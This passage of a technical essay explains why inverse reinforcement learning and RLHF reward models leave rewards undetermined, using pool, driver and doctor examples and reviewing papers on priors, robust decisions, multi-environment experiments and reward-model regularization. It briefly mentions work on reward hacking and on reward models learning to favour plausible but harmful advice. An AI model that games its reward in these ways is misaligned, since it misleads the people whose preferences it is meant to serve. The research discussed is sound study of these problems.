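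In the two-state example, suppose the four rewards have independent normal priors with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$. Once the observer knows that the person chooses A 80% of the time from either state, $d$ is normally distributed with mean 0.55 and standard deviation $0.89\sigma$. More observations of the same kind will not change this distribution. For the hoist with crossed wires, the middle 90% of the forecasts runs from 9% to 65% of the time in the pool when $\sigma=1$, and from 0.5% to 97% when $\sigma=3$.

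The average of $d$ was zero before the observer saw any choices, so the observer seems to have learned something about $d$ from the data. Gustafson explains that such indirect learning occurs when the prior links $f$ and $g$. Here the prior makes small rewards more likely than large ones, and the smallest rewards that fit the 80% happen to favour A. If the prior had treated $d$ as independent of the policy, the observer would have learned nothing about $d$.

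Comparing explanations by their posterior probability can mislead in the same way. Gustafson gives equal prior probability to two accounts of the missing HIV results, one in which they are missing at random and one with no such restriction. The data raise the probability of the first account to 79%, although no data of this kind can test whether the results are missing at random. The probability rises because fewer than 5% of the results were missing, and the prior for the second account made such a small share less likely than the prior for the first did.

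The same thing can happen in the pool example. Suppose the swimmer values either being in the water or choosing it, and the two explanations have equal prior probabilities. Each explanation has one unknown number, which has to be 2.77 for the first and 1.39 for the second to match the swimmer's behaviour. If the prior for both numbers is normal with mean zero and standard deviation 1, then with unlimited data the observer favours the second explanation by about 9 to 1, because 1.39 is less extreme than 2.77. With a standard deviation of 4, the observer favours the first by about 1.7 to 1. Both explanations predict the same behaviour, so these odds come entirely from the priors.

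### Why a flat prior does not help

A natural response is to give every possibility equal weight. But a prior that is flat on one scale is not flat on another. Suppose the observer takes $d$ to be uniform between −10 and 10 and asks what this implies for the crossed wires. The forecast share of time in the pool is $q=e^d/(e^d+4)$, and its density is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{q(1-q)}$$

which is 25 times as high at 1% as at 50%. The observer who claimed to know nothing about $d$ is now 78% sure that the swimmer will spend either less than a tenth or more than nine tenths of the time in the water. Widening the range to ±100 raises this to 98%. A prior that is flat in $q$ would put the figure at 20%.

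The observer also cannot avoid choosing a range for the rewards by making the prior flat over all numbers. Ramachandran and Amir list a constant prior over all reward functions as an option, though its total probability is infinite. Poirier warns that such priors can lead to posteriors whose total probability is also infinite. That happens here because adding a constant to every reward leaves the behaviour unchanged, so the data never rule out arbitrarily large rewards.

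Econometricians also respond by using many priors at once. *Robust Bayesian Method for Refutable Models* (2024) divides a prior into an updatable part, the beliefs about $f$, and a non-updatable part, the beliefs about $g$ given $f$. The method uses a single prior for the first part and lets the second vary. If the second part varies without limit, the forecast for the crossed wires can be anything between 0% and 100%, a range that reflects the uncertainty but is of little use. *Estimation Under Ambiguity* instead considers only priors close to a benchmark and looks for the estimate that performs best in the worst case across them. The analyst has to choose the benchmark and decide what counts as close.

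### Measuring ambiguity in a language model's objective

The width of the posterior reflects how much remains uncertain, so an observer can try to use it to measure ambiguity. Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) do this for language models in *The Alignment Auditor*. They trained several small models with RLHF to avoid toxic text, using an automatic toxicity classifier as the reward, and then tried to recover this objective from what the models wrote. For each prompt, they paired a continuation from the trained model with one from the original model and treated the trained model's continuation as preferred.

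The inferred reward is a weighted sum of features that the language model computes from the text. The prior for each weight is a bell curve centred on zero, and the likelihood is the Bradley–Terry model. Bou and colleagues split the pairs into five rounds and use each round's posterior as the next round's prior. They measure ambiguity by the log-determinant of the posterior's covariance, which in their method is the sum of the weights' log variances.

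For the one-billion-parameter model Llama-3.2-1B, they compare a single round with all five:

| | Single round | Five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Log-determinant | −196 | −897 |
| Correct predictions of the preferred text | 76.0% | 75.2% |
| Separation of toxic from non-toxic text (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) | 0.80 | 0.83 |

The posterior became much narrower, but the predictions for pairs did not improve. Bou and colleagues then used the inferred rewards to train the original model. With the reward from the first round, it learned to avoid toxic words by writing fragments such as "Edit. And". With the rewards from later rounds, it wrote fluent text, and toxicity fell about as much as with the real classifier. The posterior also helped detect irrelevant keywords that the researchers had inserted into prompts. The variance of the reward separated cases with these keywords from cases without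 them with a score of 0.86 to 0.88, where 0.5 is chance, while a toxicity score for the output reached only 0.55 to 0.58.

The reported results do not support Bou and colleagues' claim that the sequential updates "effectively eliminate non-identifiability in the reward space". Llama-3.2-1B represents text with 2,048 numbers, so if each is a feature, the fall of 701 in the log-determinant means that a typical variance was only about 29% lower. Splitting the same data into rounds cannot change an exact posterior, so the difference must come from additional data or from the paper's approximation, which treats the weights as independent.

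That approximation can hide the ambiguity that matters here. Suppose swearing and anger always occur together in the training pairs, so the comparisons determine only the sum of their two weights. If each weight starts with a variance of 1 and the data determine the sum precisely, the exact variance of each weight falls only to about 0.5, because a high weight on one can offset a low weight on the other. In a simplified version with bell-curve noise and a precision of 99 for the sum, the approximation gives each weight a variance of 0.01. This would make the score of an angry text without swearing seem nearly certain, even though the data contain no such text.

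Further rounds therefore reduce uncertainty about features that vary separately between the paired texts. They do not show how the model values features that never differ or always change together, and neither does a low log-determinant. Comparisons within a prompt also cannot reveal any reward that both continuations share, which Bou and colleagues exclude by assuming that the reward depends only on the continuation. They acknowledge that a weighted sum of fixed features is restrictive for complex behaviour.

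### Averages, worst cases and the missing scale

Skalse and Abate expect the ambiguity in IRL to be irreducible. If they are right, a machine that waited for certainty would never act. Ramachandran and Amir prove that a machine can minimize its expected loss by planning with the posterior mean reward function. Lazzati and Metelli argue for the centroid for the same reason.

Averaging requires a common scale, and optimal behaviour does not provide one. Consider again the driver who either loves the view from the coast road or dislikes the hills inland. The road has closed, and a machine has to choose between the scenic climb and the industrial estate. The two explanations are equally likely:

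| | Scenic climb | Industrial estate |
|---|---|---|
| She loves views | 2 | 0 |
| She dislikes hills | −3 | 0 |

The climb has an average reward of −0.5 and the estate 0, so the machine chooses the estate. If the rewards in the first row are doubled, they fit the driver's behaviour equally well, because a driver with those rewards would still always have taken the coast road. But the average for the climb is now 0.5, and the machine chooses the climb.

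Preparing for the worst case avoids probabilities but not this problem. The machine could maximize the lowest reward it might receive, or minimize its largest possible regret. The largest regret is 3 for the climb, if she dislikes hills, and 2 for the estate, if she loves views, so minimizing regret selects the estate. Doubling the rewards in the first row raises the estate's regret to 4 and reverses the choice. Maximizing the lowest reward is instead sensitive to constants added to each row, which behaviour does not reveal either. Subtracting 4 from both rewards in the first row makes the estate's worst case −4, below the climb's −3, so the machine would choose the climb.

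| Rule | Original rewards | First row doubled | First row lowered by 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest average reward | Estate | Climb | Estate |
| Highest worst-case reward | Estate | Estate | Climb |
| Lowest worst-case regret | Estate | Climb | Estate |

*Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (2026) finds the same sensitivity to constants in rules for economic policy and proposes a regret rule for that reason. But Lazzati and Metelli point out that in IRL, worst-case regret over the whole compatible set is infinite for every policy, so the observer has to limit the set first. In the pool example, a machine that decides where the swimmer starts can be wrong by any amount, because $d$ can be any number.

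One way to get a common scale is to rescale each candidate so that its best and worst options differ by 1. The climb and the estate then tie. But this assumes that a lover of views and a hater of hills care equally strongly, and the result depends on which options the machine considers. Suppose the map also shows a mountain pass with the same view as the climb but three times the hills, worth 2 under the first explanation and −9 under the second. Rescaling now reduces the dislike of the climb from 1 to a third. Adding the pass therefore makes the machine choose the climb, even though it would never take the pass.

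Noisy behaviour provides a better scale. If the driver took the inland road, which is hilly and has no views, instead of the coast road 5% of the time, then at temperature 1 the coast road was worth 2.94 more to her under either explanation. If the climb has the same view as the coast road and the same hills as the inland road, the two explanations balance exactly. This works only if the temperature is the same under both explanations, since a higher temperature implies larger rewards for the same choices.

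### Limiting the damage in bad cases

*Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Brown, Niekum and Petrik, 2020) seeks a compromise between optimizing for the average case and for the worst case. A vacuum cleaner optimized for the worst case might avoid an unfamiliar patch of red flooring in case it is lava, and an overcautious car might never join a busy motorway. A car optimized only for the average case might drive over an unfamiliar object on the road.

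Their method uses the *conditional value at risk*, the average result over a chosen share of the worst cases. It maximizes a blend of this number and the ordinary average, with a weight that the user sets. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the driver loves views and a 20% chance that the driver dislikes hills. The climb then has an average reward of 1 overall and −3 over the worst fifth of cases, while the estate has 0 for both. The machine chooses the climb if the user gives the ordinary average a weight above three quarters. For a finite sample of reward functions, Brown and colleagues turn the problem into a linear program, which a computer can solve efficiently.

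They can also apply the method to the difference between the machine's total reward and the demonstrator's, which removes any constant shift. If the person is noisily rational and the machine acts in the same environment from the same starting point, van der Laan and colleagues' result about differences between policies implies that potential shaping cancels too. The remaining risk then comes from having seen too few choices, but the ambiguity returns if the environment changes.

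The bad cases that a cautious machine guards against come partly from its prior. Suppose the machine has to decide whether the swimmer starts in the pool, and considers only the worst 5% of cases. With the bell-curve prior, the average of $d$ in those cases is 0.19 if $\sigma=0.2$ and −1.29 if $\sigma=1$. The machine therefore puts the swimmer in the water if $\sigma=0.2$ and leaves them on the side if $\sigma=1$. No amount of watching will show which $\sigma$ is right.

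Later work has made the approach practical for larger problems. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) adapts it to standard reinforcement learning and reports large improvements over other methods when few demonstrations leave the reward function very uncertain. Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, estimate a posterior from raw images, including in two Atari games. They infer the $Q$ values first because computing rewards from $Q$ takes one step, while computing $Q$ from rewards requires solving the whole planning problem. They recommend including situations the expert never visited because uncertainty estimates are especially useful there.

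### Asking the person

Bajgar and colleagues connect their method to Stuart Russell's proposal that machines should pursue people's preferences, start out uncertain about them, and learn them from behaviour. Such a machine has a reason to ask for more information. Their program chooses the starting state for the next demonstration, either to reduce its uncertainty as much as possible or to improve its own performance. This helps when the policy is uncertain. At the pool, however, more demonstrations from either state would only confirm the 80%, so the machine needs to ask about something on which the compatible reward functions differ.

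The machine can ignore disagreements that would not affect its decision. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) considers only policies that could still be best given the evidence so far, and asks people to compare examples of their behavior. For the driver, a hilly road without views is worse than the estate under one explanation and no better under the other, so the machine doesn't need to ask about it.

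Asking the driver whether she loves views or dislikes hills largely avoids the problem of scale, because once she answers, the machine needs only the ranking within one row of the table. The scale still determines how much effort the machine should put into asking. If the two explanations are equally likely, the expected reward is 1 with a truthful answer and 0 without it, so the answer is worth 1. Doubling the first row raises that value to 1.5.

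The machine can also leave the decision to the driver, which requires no reward function. But she may misjudge the roads. If she picks the wrong one with probability $e$ under either explanation, her expected reward with the original numbers is $1-2.5e$. Letting her choose is better than sending her through the estate if she is wrong less than 40% of the time. That threshold also depends on the scale, and estimating $e$ from her past choices requires assumptions about which were mistakes.

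## Further evidence that narrows the compatible set

Watching the swimmer in the pool example for longer only makes a machine more certain of the 80%. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) gives a short proof that the problem is general. Suppose two worlds would produce the same passive record of a person's behaviour, but a different action would be right in each. A method that uses only the record picks each action with the same probability in both worlds. The probabilities of the two right actions add up to at most 1, so in at least one world the method is wrong at least half the time.

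The proof leaves an observer three ways to narrow the compatible set. The observer can restrict the possible worlds, as penalties and priors do, change the person's circumstances, or get reliable statements from the person about their preferences.

### A second environment or discount factor

Changing the circumstances helps because potential shaping that has no effect on behaviour in one environment usually has an effect in another. Suppose a noisily rational person has the same reward function in two environments, with transition probabilities $T_1$ and $T_2$ and discount factors $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$. The formula for the compatible set gives the reward in terms of each policy, and the two expressions must be equal:

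$$\lambda\log\pi_1(a|s)+v_1(s)-\gamma_1\sum_{s'}T_1(s'|s,a)\,v_1(s')=\lambda\log\pi_2(a|s)+v_2(s)-\gamma_2\sum_{s'}T_2(s'|s,a)\,v_2(s')$$

The observer knows both policies, so only the value functions $v_1$ and $v_2$ are unknown. With $n$ states and $k$ actions, there are $nk$ linear equations for $2n$ unknowns. Cao and colleagues prove that at most one reward function, up to a constant, fits both policies if the environments are *value-distinguishing*, meaning that no shaping term in one environment is also a shaping term in the other, apart from constants.

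The crossed wires on the pool hoist are such a change. The previous forecasts gave the share of time $q$ that the swimmer would spend in the pool for each value of $d$, which is how much better off they are in the pool than beside it. Once the observer has seen the swimmer use the rewired hoist, the same formula gives $d$:

$$d=\log\frac{4q}{1-q}$$

If the swimmer still spends 80% of the time in the water, $d$ is 2.77, and if the share falls to 20%, $d$ is zero. One new percentage is therefore enough to determine $d$, which could never be determined from the old pool alone.

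Other changes also reveal $d$, some more precisely than others. This table shows how often three swimmers would choose the pool after each change. The last column shows how much an error in the observed log-odds is magnified in the estimate of $d$.

| Change | $d=2.77$ | $d=0$ | $d=-2.77$ | Error multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wires crossed | 80% | 20% | 1.5% | 1 |
| Last choice before the pool closes | 50% | 80% | 94% | 2 |
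| Discount factor rises to 0.9 | 92% | 80% | 57% | 2.5 |
| Discount factor rises to 0.51 | 80.4% | 80.0% | 79.6% | 100 |

A second environment can make the solution unique without making it stable. In theory, raising the discount factor from 0.5 to 0.51 is enough to identify the reward function. But if the swimmer's share stays near 80%, the observer needs about 62,500 choices to estimate $d$ with a standard error of 1. If the discount factor rises to 0.9 instead, about 40 choices are enough. Cao and colleagues warn that the result is stable only if the equations are well conditioned.

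Further evidence can also leave no compatible reward function. After the wires are crossed, every reward function in the compatible set predicts that the swimmer will choose the pool equally often from both states. If the swimmer chooses it 70% of the time from the water and 30% from the side, no single reward function explains the behaviour before and after. This result is useful because it shows that either the swimmer's rewards have changed or the behavioural model is wrong. The original policy alone could not have shown this, because some reward function always fits it.

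The wire experiment gives information about $d$ only if the swimmer's rewards are attached to the buttons. If the rewards depend only on where the swimmer starts and ends, the share stays at 80% for every $d$. An observer who wrongly assumed that the rewards were attached to the buttons would then infer a $d$ of 2.77, even though the experiment contained no information about it.

A change in the discount factor avoids this problem. Making someone more patient is hard, but a known chance at each step that the pool will close for good has the same effect on behaviour as a lower discount factor. Even a fixed closing date can be enough. Cao and colleagues prove that a deadline identifies an unchanging reward function if the observer knows what the final state is worth, the person can reach every state in the same number of steps, and different sequences of actions divide the time between states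 in sufficiently varied ways.

### Several people with the same rewards

The value-distinguishing condition is hard to check directly. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replace it with a calculation. They consider several noisily rational experts who share a reward function but act in different environments or have different discount factors. For two experts, the observer can identify the reward function up to a constant exactly when

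$$\operatorname{rank}\begin{pmatrix} I-\gamma_1T^1_{a_1} & I-\gamma_2T^2_{a_1}\\ \vdots & \vdots\\ I-\gamma_1T^1_{a_k} & I-\gamma_2T^2_{a_k}\end{pmatrix}=2n-1$$

where $T^i_a$ is the table of transition probabilities for action $a$ in environment $i$. The rank counts the independent equations. There are $2n$ unknowns, but a constant shift always remains, so the rank can't exceed $2n-1$. For three experts, the corresponding number is $3n-1$. The original and rewired hoists give a rank of 3, which is exactly enough for two states. The condition also held in all 100 of the randomly generated worlds that Rolland and colleagues tried, each with 18 states and 5 actions.

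If the experts differ only in their discount factors, the condition is the same as Kang's condition for a state-only reward to be unique. A second discount factor therefore does not reveal whether people prefer days to nights either.

Rolland and colleagues prove that no number of experts can identify the reward function if the state includes an *exogenous* variable, such as the weather, whose next value depends only on its current value. Suppose we add a bonus for sunshine to someone's reward function. Nothing they do changes the weather, so the bonus never changes their choices, even in a different climate. It would affect their behaviour only if they could change how much sunshine they got, for example by moving to a sunnier town.

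This ambiguity is harmless as long as the machine cannot affect the weather either. Rolland and colleagues show that rewards learned in two environments carry over to a third if and only if watching an expert in the third would not narrow the compatible set further. In a simulated grid with random wind, observing four experts who faced different wind patterns was enough to predict behaviour under a new pattern, although the reward function remained ambiguous.

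The requirement is stricter if the new environment could have any transition probabilities and safety constraints. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023), in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that transfer then requires knowing the reward function up to a constant. Constraints also create another ambiguity. Someone who keeps to a monthly petrol budget behaves like someone with no budget who dislikes spending on petrol by just the right amount. If petrol becomes cheaper, the amount of dislike that matches the budget changes, so a machine that has learned a fixed dislike will forecast incorrectly.

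An observer can also make up for too little variety by restricting the reward function. In Rolland and colleagues' model of a firm's investment, productivity is exogenous, and two experts give a rank of 552, but identifying the reward requires 799. If the observer assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of sales, remaining capital and investment, the same two experts determine it exactly. This restriction is a regularizer, so the result is only as good as the choice of features.

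### Designed tasks

An observer can design tasks for the person instead of waiting for circumstances to change. Amin and Singh (2016) study this approach in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, for a person who acts optimally and whose reward depends only on the state. They first suppose the observer can choose any transition probabilities.

The experimenter first finds the best and worst states with a knockout tournament. For each pair of states, the person can stay in one or move to the other, and their choice shows which state they like at least as much as the other. One experiment can test all the remaining states in pairs, so each experiment halves the number of candidates. The experimenter then places every other state on a scale from 0 (the worst state) to 1 (the best). In each of these states, the person can either stay forever or take a gamble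 that puts them permanently in the worst state with probability $\alpha$ and in the best state otherwise. If the person is indifferent at $\alpha=0.3$, the state is worth 0.7. Each gamble experiment halves the range of possible values for all these states at once, so about 27 experiments in total are enough to measure 1,000 states to within 0.01.

Cao and colleagues need only two environments because they observe a noisily rational person. An optimal person's choice shows only which option they prefer, so Amin and Singh have to measure the strength of the preference by varying the odds. Their method cannot recover the overall scale of the rewards, and it has to exclude people who are indifferent to everything.

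Amin and Singh consider complete control of the environment unrealistic, so they also study an experimenter who can only put up walls in a maze. Suppose someone always takes the shortest path to square $x$. They may also like square $y$ and pass through it whenever it lies on a shortest path. If a new wall puts $x$ far away and the person settles at $y$ instead, the experimenter learns that $y$ is valuable and roughly how it compares with $x$. Their program always picks the maze guaranteed to rule out the most reward functions, and they prove that it needs only slightly more mazes than the best possible strategy. In their simulations, one square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest nothing. With a single maze, even the best of the many versions they tried misjudged some square by more than 5 on average.

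A person's help can't fully replace a variety of environments. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) points out that in cooperative IRL, where a person actively tries to show a machine what they want, the ambiguity remains if the two share only one environment. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives the first algorithms that choose environments to reduce this ambiguity with a guarantee on how many demonstrations they need.

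### Decisions under uncertainty

People face gambles like those of Amin and Singh in everyday life. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw and Russell, 2021) shows that decisions made under uncertainty reveal preferences that clear decisions do not. No official would quarantine a traveller who certainly does not have a disease, so letting that traveller go reveals nothing about the official's preferences. When the traveller has some symptoms and no test result, the decision depends on how the official weighs public health against individual freedom.

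Their main example is a doctor deciding whether to treat a patient for a heart attack. Treating a healthy patient has a loss of $c$, and failing to treat a heart attack has a loss of $1-c$. If the probability of a heart attack is $q$, treatment has an expected loss of $(1-q)c$ and no treatment has an expected loss of $q(1-c)$. The doctor should therefore treat whenever $q$ is at least $c$. A doctor who starts treating at a probability of 10% considers a missed heart attack nine times as bad as a needless treatment.

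The observer only has to find the threshold at which the doctor's decisions switch. Laidlaw and Russell prove that the number of decisions needed to find it to within $\varepsilon$ grows in proportion to $1/(p_c\varepsilon)$, where $p_c$ measures how common cases near the threshold are. If every case is clear, $p_c$ is zero and no number of decisions is enough.

The probability at which a person takes a precaution shows how much worse they consider one mistake than another. Optimal behaviour otherwise leaves this ratio undetermined. This evidence can also help infer the values of the parent who never leaves a toddler alone beside the pool. If the parent gets up to check the gate whenever the chance that it is open exceeds 1%, they consider an unchecked open gate 99 times as bad as a needless trip.

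The behavioural model here is a person who minimizes expected cost, but Laidlaw and Russell can partly relax this assumption. The observer can still recover $c$ when the doctor follows the best rule of a limited kind, such as one that ignores part of the patient's record, provided the observer knows which kind. Otherwise, recovery also requires a smoothness condition on the kinds of rule the doctor might be using.

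### Separating beliefs from preferences

An observer can infer the doctor's preferences from the threshold only if they know what the doctor believes. A doctor who treats patients with a 10% risk may consider a missed heart attack nine times as bad as a needless treatment. Another doctor who treats the same patients may consider both mistakes equally bad but wrongly believe the risk is 50%. The same problem arises with the crossed wires. If the swimmer does not know about the change and keeps pressing the old buttons, they will spend 20% of the time in the pool, as would a swimmer with a $d$ of zero.

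Econometricians usually assume *rational expectations*, meaning that people's beliefs match the true probabilities. Rawat and Rust call this a strong assumption. They also describe a study that instead treats the reward as known and infers beliefs. It assumes that professional tennis players get a reward of 1 for winning a game and 0 for losing it. With some restrictions on the form of the beliefs, it infers from the direction of the players' serves how they think each direction affects their chances of winning.

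To learn both a person's beliefs and their preferences, an observer needs to see different kinds of choices. *Scrutiny and Conservatism* (2026) proves that the observer can do this in two steps, even when the person's beliefs vary from one occasion to the next. Choices between options that do not depend on the uncertain event determine the person's utility function up to scale and a constant. Choices between bets on the event then determine how their beliefs are distributed. The method assumes that a prize is worth the same to the person whether or not the event happens. This assumption fails for a farmer who needs money most in a drought, and who might therefore bet on a drought without expecting one.

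A statistical model can also estimate preferences and decision-making flaws together. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) does this for language models, so that uncertainty about how they decide widens the estimates of what they prefer. It takes the dynamics of the game and the partner's behaviour as known, and it assumes independent priors for preferences and flaws. If the choices cannot distinguish preferences from flaws, these priors determine how much of the behaviour each explains.

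### Comparisons and statements

Asking the swimmer whether they would rather start in the pool or beside it would reveal $d$ directly. At temperature 1, the swimmer with $d = 2.77$ would choose the pool 94% of the time, the one with $d = 0$ half the time, and the one with $d = -2.77$ only 6% of the time. This works because potential shaping cancels only between paths from the same starting point, and the two options start in different places.

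Answers to other questions depend on how people interpret the questions. Suppose the swimmer compares two short clips, one of a person staying in the pool for a step and one of a person climbing out. If the swimmer judges only what happens in the clips, the log-odds of preferring to stay are $1.39-0.5d$, so an observer can infer $d$ from the answer. If the swimmer also considers where each clip leaves the person, the log-odds are 1.39 whatever $d$ is. An observer who wrongly assumes that the swimmer judges only the clips will therefore always infer that $d$ is zero.

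Comparisons from several people raise a further problem, because some may be careless or even answer the opposite of what they think. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) treats each person's log-odds as their reliability multiplied by a shared difference in reward, and shows that the comparisons determine only this product. Changing the sign of every reward and every reliability would produce the same answers. The observer can find out who disagrees with whom, but has to assume that at least one person is trustworthy to know which side is right.

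Interpreting plain statements requires a model of the speaker too. "I love the pool" could come from someone who likes being in the water or from someone who loves diving in. A more specific question could distinguish the two, if the swimmer is honest and knows the answer. Laidlaw and Russell also note that people may judge options differently when someone describes them than when they experience them, which is one reason to prefer observed decisions.

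### When the person or the environment does not cooperate

Combining evidence from different environments requires the same reward function in all of them. Suppose the swimmer likes being in the water, but loses interest in it around the time the electrician crosses the wires. The swimmer now spends half their time in the pool, so the formula gives a $d$ of 1.39. The resulting rewards fit the behaviour before and after the change perfectly, and the share is the same from both states, so nothing in the data reveals the error. But these rewards put a value on the choice of button, which this swimmer never cared about.

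The observer also cannot test the person in every environment. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove in their later work that, besides the ambiguity from potential shaping, behaviour does not determine the rewards of any situation that the person never reaches. Some of these situations are too dangerous to create. For example, it would be wrong to leave a toddler beside a pool to learn how much the parent would mind. The observer can use hypothetical questions or milder risks instead, but must then assume that the results apply to the real danger.

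### Whether experiments can reveal the planner

All these methods assume some planner, a rule that maps rewards to behaviour. If the planner is unknown, observing behaviour in any number of environments does not remove the ambiguity that Armstrong and Mindermann found. Even if we assume that the planner works the same way in every environment, we cannot distinguish a reward function from its negative.

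The observer can narrow the compatible set further by changing the reward in a known way while the planner stays fixed. Suppose an attendant pays the swimmer €1 for every choice of the pool, and the share of pool choices rises from 80% to 90%. The log-odds rise by 0.81, so the original preference of 1.39 is worth about €1.71. A swimmer who minimized rewards would have chosen the pool less often, and one who ignored rewards would not have changed. The rise therefore rules out both planners and lets the observer measure the preference in euros, as long as the swimmer wants the money. If the share had fallen, the swimmer might be minimizing rewards or might simply dislike being paid to swim.

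However, payments can't reveal a constant bias. Let $p$ be the planner, $R$ the reward function and $x$ the payment, so that the observer sees the policy $p(R+x)$ for several values of $x$. Now take any other reward function $R'$ and a planner $p'$ that adds the same error to every reward before acting:

$$p'(Z)=p(Z+R-R')$$

Then $p'(R'+x)=p(R+x)$ for every payment $x$, so $R'$ fits all the data as well as $R$ does. For example, a smoker might give up cigarettes for €20 a day but not for €15. This shows how strongly the smoker is drawn to cigarettes, but not how much of the attraction is enjoyment rather than addiction.

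To detect such a bias, the observer needs tasks in which they know the whole reward function, not just a change in it. Shah and colleagues assume they have such tasks and learn a planner from them. A planner that minimizes rewards would fail to fit those tasks, and so would one that adds a constant error, provided that the error affects behaviour there. The claim that a person's rationality remains unknown however many environments are observed is therefore false if somebody knows what the person wants in some tasks and the person makes the same kinds of mistakes in the others. It is reasonable to assume that a tennis player in a professional match wants to win, but watching more tennis won't show whether the player makes the same kinds of mistakes when choosing a pension.

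## Reward models for language models and the values they inherit

Chatbot developers face this kind of inverse problem whenever they use RLHF. The reward function they fit to people's comparisons is a neural network called the *reward model*. It takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number, and the developers then train the language model to write answers that get high numbers.

### What the comparisons leave open

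Let $r(x,y)$ be the reward of answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The forward map from rewards to choices is again the Bradley–Terry model, here written as $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$, where $z$ is one answer's lead in reward over the other. A lead of 1 wins 73% of comparisons and a lead of 3 wins 95%. To invert the map, the developers adjust the network to minimize

$$-\log\sigma\bigl(r(x,y^+)-r(x,y^-)\bigr)$$

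averaged over the recorded comparisons, where $y^+$ is the answer the person chose and $y^-$ the one they rejected. When people disagree, an unrestricted fit follows the Borda count described earlier. But even unanimous comparisons do not determine the reward.

The formula uses only differences in reward between answers to the same prompt. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Helping or Herding?* that $r(x,y)+C(x)$ therefore fits the data as well as $r(x,y)$ for any function $C$ of the prompt. This is the compatible set from earlier, with the prompt as the state and no future to discount. For example, a reward model could score every answer to a medical question 50 points above every response to a request for a poem without contradicting any comparison.

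The constant does no harm when a program only has to choose between answers to one prompt. It matters when developers combine several reward models, for example by using the lowest score as a precaution. Suppose one model gives two answers 3 and 1, and another gives them 10 and 11. The lowest scores are 3 and 1, so the first answer wins. If the other model's constant were 20 lower, the lowest scores would be −10 and −9, and the second answer would win. To fix the constant, Eisenstein and colleagues add a small penalty to the loss:

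$$\eta\,\bigl(r(x,y^+)+r(x,y^-)\bigr)^2$$

This pulls the two rewards in each pair towards opposite sides of zero. It is a convention, like the anchors econometricians use. With one pair per prompt, it implies that two excellent answers to one prompt have the same average reward as two terrible answers to another.

The comparisons also don't determine the reward for answers unlike any that people compared. If the reward model stored a separate number for every possible answer, most of those numbers would never change during training. A network scores every answer, but its scores for unfamiliar ones depend heavily on its state before training.

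### How the starting network fills the gap

Developers usually build a reward model from a pretrained language model. In the procedure described in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (2022), they copy the model's weights, replace its final layer with a randomly initialized one that outputs a single number, and train the whole network on the comparisons.

The equation $x+2y=2$ from the first section shows why the starting point matters. Suppose a program starts from a guess and repeatedly moves in the direction that reduces the squared error fastest, much as a neural network does in training. Every step is a multiple of (1, 2), so $2x-y$ never changes. From (0, 0) the program ends at (0.4, 0.8), the solution with the smallest sum of squares. From (3, 0) it ends at (2.8, −0.4). In both cases it finds the solution nearest its starting point, so the starting point acts as a regularizer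 even without an explicit penalty.

Stopping early has a similar effect. The nearly parallel equations $x+y=2$ and $x+1.01y=2.02$ have the solution (0, 2). Gradient descent on half the squared error, starting at (0, 0) with a step size of 0.25, gets close to (1, 1) in one step but takes about 110,000 more to cover half the remaining distance to the solution. A developer who stops after 1,000 steps gets almost the same answer as with Tikhonov's penalty.

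Part of this argument carries over exactly to a reward model if the developers train only its final layer. The reward is then $w\cdot h(x,y)$, where $h$ is a list of features that the pretrained network computes from the text and $w$ is a list of weights. Each comparison moves $w$ only along $h(x,y^+)-h(x,y^-)$, the difference in features between the preferred answer $y^+$ and the rejected answer $y^-$. If no compared pair differs in some direction, the component of $w$ in that direction keeps its random starting value, however many comparisons there are. Training the whole network changes the features too, so the result is no longer exact. But the pretrained network still determines which texts start with similar features, and so how a judgement about one answer affects the scores of others.

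That effect can extend beyond the training data. In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026), reward models learned from 1,000 comparisons to favour plausible but harmful advice on topics such as medicine and finance. This preference carried over to open-ended general questions that were not among the comparisons, but a harmless preference about politeness, taught in the same way, did not.

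Developers can also add an explicit penalty to protect the pretrained features, which training with a random final layer can distort. Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, keep the original text-generating layer alongside the new one and minimize

$$(1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{reward}}+\alpha\,L_{\text{text}}$$

where $L_{\text{reward}}$ is the Bradley–Terry loss and $L_{\text{text}}$ is a loss for generating text. With 400,000 comparisons, their most stable version raised accuracy from 72.1% to 73.2% on held-out comparisons from the same collection, and from 73.4% to 79.8% on a different dataset. Preserving the base model's features is therefore a sensible way to predict preferences between unfamiliar answers. It also gives the base model more influence over answers that the comparisons do not cover.

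### The later penalty on the language model

Another penalty applies once the reward model is finished. Developers typically train the language model's policy $\pi$ to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)]-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

where $\pi_0$ is the language model before this stage and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two. Like the entropy bonus, this penalty acts on the policy and does not help to choose between reward functions. The best policy is proportional to $\pi_0(y|x)\exp(r(x,y)/\lambda)$. The constant $C(x)$ cancels, but the starting model's habits do not. Suppose it writes one answer 10% of the time and another 90% of the time, and the reward model scores the first 2 points higher. With $\lambda=1$, the trained model still writes the first answer only 45% of the time.

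Eisenstein and colleagues note that this penalty can limit how far a language model exploits errors in the reward model, but does not correct those errors. Pretraining can therefore influence a chatbot both through its starting policy and through the network the developers used to build the reward model.

### Agency words and communion words

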